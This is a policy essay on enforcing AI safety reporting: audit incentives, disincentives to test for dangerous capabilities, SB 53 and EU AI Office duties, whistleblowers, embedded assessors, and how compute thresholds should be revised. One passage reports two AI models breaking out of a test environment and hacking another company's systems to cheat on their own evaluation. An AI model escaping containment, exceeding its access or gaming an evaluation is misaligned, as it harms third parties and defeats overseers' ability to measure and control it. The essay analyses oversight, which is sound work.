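Audits that deter every false report will find none, so an agency that spends $1 million a year confirming honest figures will come under pressure to spend the money elsewhere. Once developers expect the audits to stop, they can start lying. Pollrich (2017) describes this commitment problem in *Mediated audits*, where a costly audit is no longer in the regulator's interest once reports are informative. It is also hard for outsiders to tell whether the regulator chose its targets at random and whether it put any effort into examining them.

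In the example with 20 low reports, suppose that uncovering a false one is worth $10 million to the agency. An audit costs $500,000, so it is worthwhile only if at least 5 percent of the reports are false. An agency that decides each year whether to audit can't deter lying completely. Developers will lie often enough to make about one report in 20 false, and the agency will audit about 10 percent of all the low reports. An agency that committed to auditing slightly more than 10 percent would spend almost the same and receive no false reports.

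Legislators can help by requiring a minimum number of audits a year and providing money reserved for them. A public draw would show developers that the selection was random, though not that the audits were thorough. The agency also needs to explain in advance that a run of clean audits may mean the policy is working, because legislators will otherwise see the audits as a waste of money.

### Choosing not to know

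A developer can't report what it doesn't know, and a duty to report gives it a reason not to find out. Kaplow and Shavell list ignorance among the reasons people fail to report, for example when a firm is unaware that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. In their main model, though, everyone knows what they have done.

Suppose a test costs a developer $200,000 and has a one-in-five chance of finding that its model can attack power grids. If the test finds this ability, the developer can remove most of the danger and avoid $3 million in expected lawsuit costs. Reporting the finding brings extra duties that cost $5 million.

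If weak enforcement makes the expected penalty for hiding the result only $100,000, the developer runs the test, keeps the result secret and gains an average of 0.2 × ($3 million − $0.1 million) − $0.2 million = $380,000. If enforcement is strong enough to make it report, testing brings an average loss of 0.2 × ($5 million − $3 million) + $0.2 million = $600,000, so it doesn't test. Stronger enforcement therefore leaves undiscovered a danger that the developer would otherwise have found and reduced in secret.

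The regulator can make reporting cheaper. In this example, the developer tests voluntarily if reporting costs it no more than $2 million. Alternatively, the law can require the test, and an expected penalty above $600,000 for skipping it would be enough to make the developer test. But a legal duty to test is hard to enforce when a developer can run the test with little effort, so the regulator may need outsiders to test for the most dangerous abilities.

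Training compute is less exposed to this problem than newly discovered risks are, because European developers have to keep track of compute anyway. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* points out that California developers don't have to report the details of a risk, or update their assessment when they discover a new one. Looking for new risks therefore at least doesn't create a reporting duty, but the state has to rely on employees to learn about those risks before they cause harm.

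### What developers must report in 2026

In California, frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers' summaries of internal risks are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule in writing, according to a provision quoted in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

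The state may not know which developers have to report. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the only publicly known frontier developers on 26 January 2026 were xAI and OpenAI, and only OpenAI was known to be a large frontier developer. Anthropic and Google were also among the leading laboratories, but whether they were covered depended on compute figures they had not published.

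The duty to report incidents also depends on how the law defines an incident. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other companies. Stan reported that they did so to cheat on their own evaluation. *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (Governor of California, September 2026) lists a broader definition of "critical safety incident" among the changes under consideration, which would cover such a loss of control.

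Settling what counts as a reportable incident can take years. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) compares the problem to a 2022 American law on reporting cyberattacks, which still had no settled definition four years later. A broad definition can bring in more reports than the office can investigate. If developers file 500 reports, 5 of them serious, and the office can investigate only 50, chosen at random, it will investigate an average of one in ten of the serious incidents. Kaplow and Shavell found that when reports are costly to process, it may be best not to require them for minor acts.

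The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on implementing SB 53, says California has yet to decide how to triage incident information, which companies to cover and how much detail to require in their safety frameworks. It describes the law as trusting companies to design and disclose their safety practices while giving the government power to verify their claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement has to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

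The objection is largely right about the law as it stands. A power to act on false reports does little without a regular way to find them, and California has since begun to create one. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) set out recommendations for compulsory outside testing at every stage from training to deployment, wider incident reporting and emergency shutdown powers, which would need further legislation.

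The EU AI Office can already demand information from developers. Its first formal requests, in August, were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler takes them as a sign that officials expect developers to have their documents ready. A developer that has been asked a direct question will find it harder to claim ignorance, and if it answers falsely, the Office has a record to compare with other evidence later.

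A staff of 36 may be enough to deter false reports if fines are large. Suppose the Office thoroughly investigates one of eighteen models each year and has a 30 percent chance of finding any concealment. A developer hiding something would then have about a 1.7 percent chance of being caught, so the maximum fine of $300 million would be just enough to deter concealment that saves $5 million. If the Office usually imposed a tenth of the maximum, it would need ten such investigations a year. The same staff would also be checking developers' safety plans.

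### Whistleblowers and cloud providers

Employees can raise the chance of detection more cheaply than inspectors can. Suppose 20 people know that their company has hidden an incident, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 percent. If legal protection covers only five of them and the other 15 are one-fifth as likely to report it, the chance falls to about 8 percent.

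SB 53's protection has gaps of this kind. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes that it leaves out contractors, consultants, external auditors, and employees whose work does not directly address the risk of critical safety incidents. Excluding auditors is especially odd because the state wants to rely on them. California also lets members of the public report incidents, which helps when an incident is visible from outside. The EU AI Office has opened separate tools for whistleblowers and complaints, and a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models. Those companies may notice when a model does not behave as its documentation describes.

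Cloud providers' billing and usage records offer evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to speak, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates using them as possible today. It also cites software that identified AI training jobs with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model, though nobody has systematically tested it on customers trying to disguise their work. President Biden's 2023 executive order would have made some providers report large training runs and verify foreign customers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

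A single provider's records can also miss a run that crosses the threshold. If a developer divides 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP equally among three providers, each records only 4 × 10^25. An agency would have to know that the three figures belonged to the same model and add them. Developers that own their data centres have no independent provider, but their electricity bills offer a rough check. If each of 10,000 chips, with its share of cooling and other equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the nine-and-a-half-month run needed to reach 10^26 FLOP uses about 97 gigawatt-hours. However, answering customers' questions could use the same amount of electricity.

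### Assessors inside the companies

The newest source of evidence is people from outside organisations who work inside the laboratories. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and had signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Dmytro Syzov's Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) gives the terms of METR's access. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR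 may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

METR's early reports show both the value and the limits of this access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models were low in mid-July. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Someone who read only the company's report would not have had the same evidence for that judgment.

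In the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. Outsiders have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see, but Anthropic can't easily use redactions to make an unfavourable assessment look favourable.

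These arrangements are voluntary, so a developer with more to hide can decline to invite assessors or choose ones who ask less. The September order in California raised the possibility of requiring frontier companies to host a designated verification organisation on site, which would prevent both. But permanent assessors would also reduce how much self-reporting saves on enforcement. Kaplow and Shavell compare such monitoring to roadside police, whose numbers hardly fall if some drivers confess to speeding.

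An assessor with access can still miss deliberate deception. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which was the best existing practice in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what a company tells them. At the second, a near-term goal for the leading developers, they use more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels was yet technically or organisationally feasible. A clean audit at the lowest level should therefore raise a regulator's estimate of p only slightly.

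Auditors also need an incentive to be honest. Suppose an auditor expects $10 million in future fees from a developer and has a 40 percent chance of losing them if it reports a serious problem. Honesty then costs it $4 million on average. The auditing proposal recommends disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors, and waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers. It also calls for an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. If that body re-examined 5 percent of audits, and an auditor found to have hidden a problem lost $100 million of business, concealment would cost $5 million on average. That is more than honesty costs, so the auditor would report the problem.

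## Revising the threshold as the technology changes

Even if every developer reports its compute honestly, a threshold that suits the technology one year may be wrong a few years later. Leading developers keep training larger models, so a fixed threshold gradually covers models that are no longer close to the most advanced. Better methods also reduce the compute that a dangerous capability requires, so some dangerous models fall below the threshold.

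Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* estimates that the compute used to train notable models has grown 4.4 times a year since 2010. At that rate, a developer whose models always use a hundredth as much training compute as the leading developer's would pass any fixed compute threshold a little over three years after the leader.

### How many models the thresholds cover

In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 publicly announced models that it believed had been trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that might have been. Twelve developers made the 33 models, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. A threshold therefore covers far fewer companies than models. Two models on the list were above 10^26 FLOP: Grok 3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4.

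The table compares that list and a later count with two sets of projections from spring 2025. Kumar and Manning give a 90 percent range around each median. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median scenario and two more extreme ones.

| Count or projection | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's list, mid-2025 | 33, and 22 uncertain | 2 |
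| Kumar and Manning's projection for the end of 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| Epoch AI's projection for 2026 | Not given | About 10 |
| Epoch AI's data as CSIS used them, May 2026 | About 18 | 3 |
| Kumar and Manning's projection for the end of 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| Epoch AI's projection for the start of 2027 | Not given | About 30 (10 to 80 across scenarios) |

The May 2026 count of models above 10^25 FLOP is well below the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range for five months earlier. Taken at face value, this means the projections were too high, but the drop from 33 models to about 18 shows that the two public counts aren't comparable. Individual estimates have also changed a lot. In mid-2025, Epoch AI put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, yet a year later GPT-4.5 was counted among the three models above 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 was not. Epoch AI gave no figure for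 eight of the 33 models on the earlier list.

Some of the shortfall may be real, because developers turned to reasoning training, which improved their models without larger runs. Outsiders can't tell how much is real and how much comes from missing data. The AI Office can judge this better because it receives developers' notifications.

The projections also leave some models out. Both cover only models notable enough for Epoch AI's database. Epoch AI also counts by training run, so it counts DeepSeek's V3 and the R1 model built on it as one. A law that treated each major variant as a separate model would cover more models.

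### How quickly dangerous models slip below

Suppose a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today and the compute needed for it halves every year. It will take 5 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and 2.5 × 10^25 after two. After three years it will take 1.25 × 10^25, so a developer could build a model with that capability and stay far below the American threshold. About four months later, the developer could stay below the European one too.

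Halving the threshold each year is probably too slow. Mertens and colleagues estimated a 7.5-fold cut in the compute needed to reach a given capability, which is a factor of about 3.2 a year if we take their period as 21 months. If the compute needed starts at 10^26 operations and falls by a factor of f each year, it is 10^26 / f^t after t years.

| Yearly factor f | Compute needed after 1 year | After 3 years | Time until it falls below 10^25 |
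|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.7 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 5.7 years |
| 2 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 1.25 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3.2 (Mertens and colleagues) | 3.1 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 2.0 years |
| 5 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 8.0 × 10^23 | 1.4 years |

Compounded over three years, the fastest and slowest rates in the table give results that differ by a factor of 37. The figure of 3.2 comes from general test scores and an earlier generation of models, and progress in hacking or virology may be faster or slower. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, notes that experiments to measure efficiency at the largest scales are prohibitively expensive and that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly. A regulator could get a more direct measure by recording each year the smallest training run that has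 produced a model able to pass a fixed hacking test.

### Raising or lowering the threshold

Suppose a legislature sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP today. If it wants to keep covering models of the same capability, and the compute needed to reach that capability falls by a factor of 3.2 a year, it will have to lower the threshold to about 3 × 10^24 after three years. If it wants to keep covering only models close to the largest, and the largest grow 4.4 times a year, it will have to raise the threshold to about 8.5 × 10^27 by then. The two thresholds differ by a factor of about 2,800, so one threshold can't serve both aims.

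Current laws don't settle which aim matters more. The EU's comparison with the most advanced models suggests raising the threshold as those models improve, while the American definition of catastrophic risk, in deaths and dollars, suggests lowering it as dangerous capabilities require less compute. But a threshold that kept falling would cover many harmless models. In mid-2025, Epoch AI counted at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP.

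Erben, Negele and colleagues would use compute only to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they advised the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26. They say a threshold might have to rise because compute grows, because a regulator can assess only so many models, and because a capability may become less dangerous as society adapts, for example by using AI to defend against attacks. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort and rely on other powers to deal with dangerous capabilities in smaller models.

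The existing European threshold suits the proposal's aim better than the proposed 10^26, going by the public count of May 2026. If that count missed most recent models, 10^26 may be the better choice. The proposal also relies on the Commission to designate small but dangerous models, and the Commission does not appear to have designated any yet.

### The ratchet effect

If regulators revise a threshold based on what developers' models can do, developers may start hiding those capabilities. Economists call this the *ratchet effect* and first studied it in planned economies, where a factory that beat its target usually got a higher one the next year.

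Martin Weitzman modelled the factory's choice in 1980. Suppose it earns a bonus b for each unit above its target, and each year the planner closes a share λ of any gap between output and target. An extra unit today earns b but raises every later target. With an interest rate of r, the extra unit is worth only

b × r / (r + λ).

If r is 10 percent and λ is 50 percent, the factory keeps the equivalent of a sixth of the bonus, so it has much less reason to produce more. In 1985, Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole analysed a planner who doesn't know how productive a factory is and can't promise to ignore what they learn. A productive factory may then imitate an unproductive one to avoid harder terms later.

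Suppose Birch has trained a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, below the American threshold. If it publishes the model's hacking scores, it will gain $25 million in sales this year. But legislators will learn from the scores that models of this size can be dangerous, and they will lower the threshold to 5 × 10^25. The duties will then cost Birch $40 million next year. Publishing would lose Birch $15 million over the two years, so it withholds the scores or releases a weaker version, and legislators leave the threshold unchanged.

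Legislators could promise that duties on newly covered developers will cost no more than $20 million in the first year. Birch would then gain $5 million by publishing. Suppose its model would cause $200 million of harm next year without any duties, $100 million with the limited duties, and $50 million with the full duties. The promise would reduce the harm from $200 million to $100 million, because without it Birch would not publish and no duties would apply.

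The promise becomes harder to keep as risk rises. Once Birch has published, legislators could impose the full duties anyway, which would prevent another $50 million of harm for an extra $20 million in costs. If the model would have caused $800 million of harm, breaking the promise would prevent another $200 million for the same extra cost. Birch can work this out too, and will publish only if it thinks the chance of a broken promise is below 25 percent. A narrow written exception for emergencies may therefore be better than a promise that nobody believes.

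Independent evidence can make the promise unnecessary. If outside evaluators would discover Birch's hacking ability with probability q even if Birch stayed silent, silence costs Birch $25 million in sales and saves it an average of $40 × (1 − q) million. Birch therefore does better by publishing when q is above 37.5 percent. The ratchet is also weaker when no single developer's results decide the outcome. If Birch's scores raised the chance of a lower threshold by only 10 percentage points, silence would save it an expected $4 million. At the frontier, however, one developer's results may well be decisive.

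The federal response to Claude Mythos in 2026 gives developers some reason to fear the ratchet, because the restrictions followed reports of what the model could do. No developer is known to have hidden a capability for this reason. Strong results also attract customers and investors, which may matter more to the leading laboratories than the burden of stricter rules.

### Four ways to revise a threshold

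| Rule | Who can influence it | What developers would do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | Legislators and those who lobby them | Stop just below it, with a more capable model each year |
| Scheduled indexing | Nobody, unless legislators reopen the law | Delay a run until the threshold rises, or release a model before it falls |
| Agency discretion | The agency, its advisers and developers that supply evidence | Choose which results to share, and when |
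| Relative line, such as a tenth of the largest training run | Developers of the largest models | Overstate or understate the largest run, depending on which rivals that would cover |

Indexing is the hardest of the three moving rules to manipulate, but it depends on a forecast. Suppose a threshold starts at a tenth of the largest training run and is multiplied by 4.4 each year. If the largest run only doubles each year, the threshold will overtake it within three years and the law will cover nobody. If the threshold starts at the same level but doubles each year while the largest run grows by a factor of 4.4, the threshold will fall to less than a hundredth of the largest run in three years.

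Large yearly increases in the threshold also give developers a reason to delay training runs. A developer planning a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP in December could wait until January, when the threshold would rise from 10^26 to 4.4 × 10^26 and the run would fall below it. Monthly increases of 13 percent would produce the same yearly growth, but developers would gain little by waiting for the next one.

A threshold set relative to the largest model adjusts to actual growth and gives an agency a steady workload. Kumar and Manning project that each year from 2025 to 2028, between 14 and 16 new models will be within a factor of ten of the largest, though their 90 percent ranges run from 6 to 35. Developers also can't escape a relative threshold by all shrinking their models together, because the threshold would fall too.

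The main weakness of a threshold set as a fraction of the largest training run is that one developer's duties depend on what its rivals do. Before Grok 3 came out, the largest model on Epoch AI's list was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at an estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would have been 5 × 10^24. Grok 3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26, would have immediately raised it to 4.6 × 10^25. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would all have dropped below the threshold without becoming any safer.

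The leader can also use such a threshold against its rivals by underreporting its largest training run. If the leader has trained a model with 10^27 FLOP, the threshold is 10^26, and a rival whose largest run used 9 × 10^25 is exempt. If the leader reports only 8 × 10^26, the threshold falls to 8 × 10^25 and covers the rival, while the leader is above it either way. Erben, Negele and colleagues suggest following the general trend among frontier models instead of the single largest run. A regulator could also use the median of the five leading developers' largest runs, which no single developer can move very far.

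Of the four rules, only agency discretion can take account of new evidence about danger. Erben, Negele and colleagues lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, and also recommend formal reviews twice a year. They warn that a developer might disclose a capability it has no plans to release, to shift the threshold to its advantage. Discretion also makes planning harder, since a training run typically takes two to six months and the threshold could change before it ends. They propose publishing the range in which the next threshold is likely to be, and suggest that a minimum period between changes could provide stability.

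The best compromise seems to be to let an agency change the threshold within published limits. For example, the law could allow one change a year, by no more than a factor of four, with six months' notice except in an emergency. Limiting the size of each change would reduce the ratchet effect, because a developer that revealed a dangerous capability would know how far the agency could normally tighten the threshold in response. A factor of four a year would also let the agency follow either of the trends described above at roughly its current speed.

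### Powers to revise and how governments have used them

Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act as technology evolves (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). The Commission adopts a delegated act itself, and the act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the Commission could change the number, add further thresholds or both.

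Adding a threshold could resolve the conflict between the two aims. The Commission could raise the existing threshold as the largest models grow, and lower the new one as dangerous capabilities spread to smaller models. The new threshold would trigger only a cheap test.

The Commission does not appear to have used the power by early December 2026. In February, an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, ahead of work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model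 threshold* (undated) reported that governments would be briefed on the Commission's plans in September.

In May, EU legislators amended parts of the AI Act other than the compute threshold, mainly to postpone deadlines. The European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, updated in October, lists no change to the threshold. The topics that the European Commission published from the scientific panel's November meeting included cyber risk and loss of control, but not the threshold.

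California's SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change the 10^26 figure because it is in the statute. Requiring legislation protects developers from sudden changes, but a bill can easily take a year, and in that time the compute needed for a given capability may fall by a factor of three. If California alone revised its law, it would also no longer match the New York and Illinois laws.

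The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to avoid such differences by having the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a technical body in the Commerce Department, write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly, in consultation with industry. This would replace separate state revisions with one process run by people who can test models. But the consultation would give developers a chance to choose which evidence the agency sees, so the agency would need independent access to models to check what developers report. It would also still need a compute threshold so that developers know before training whether to prepare for tests.
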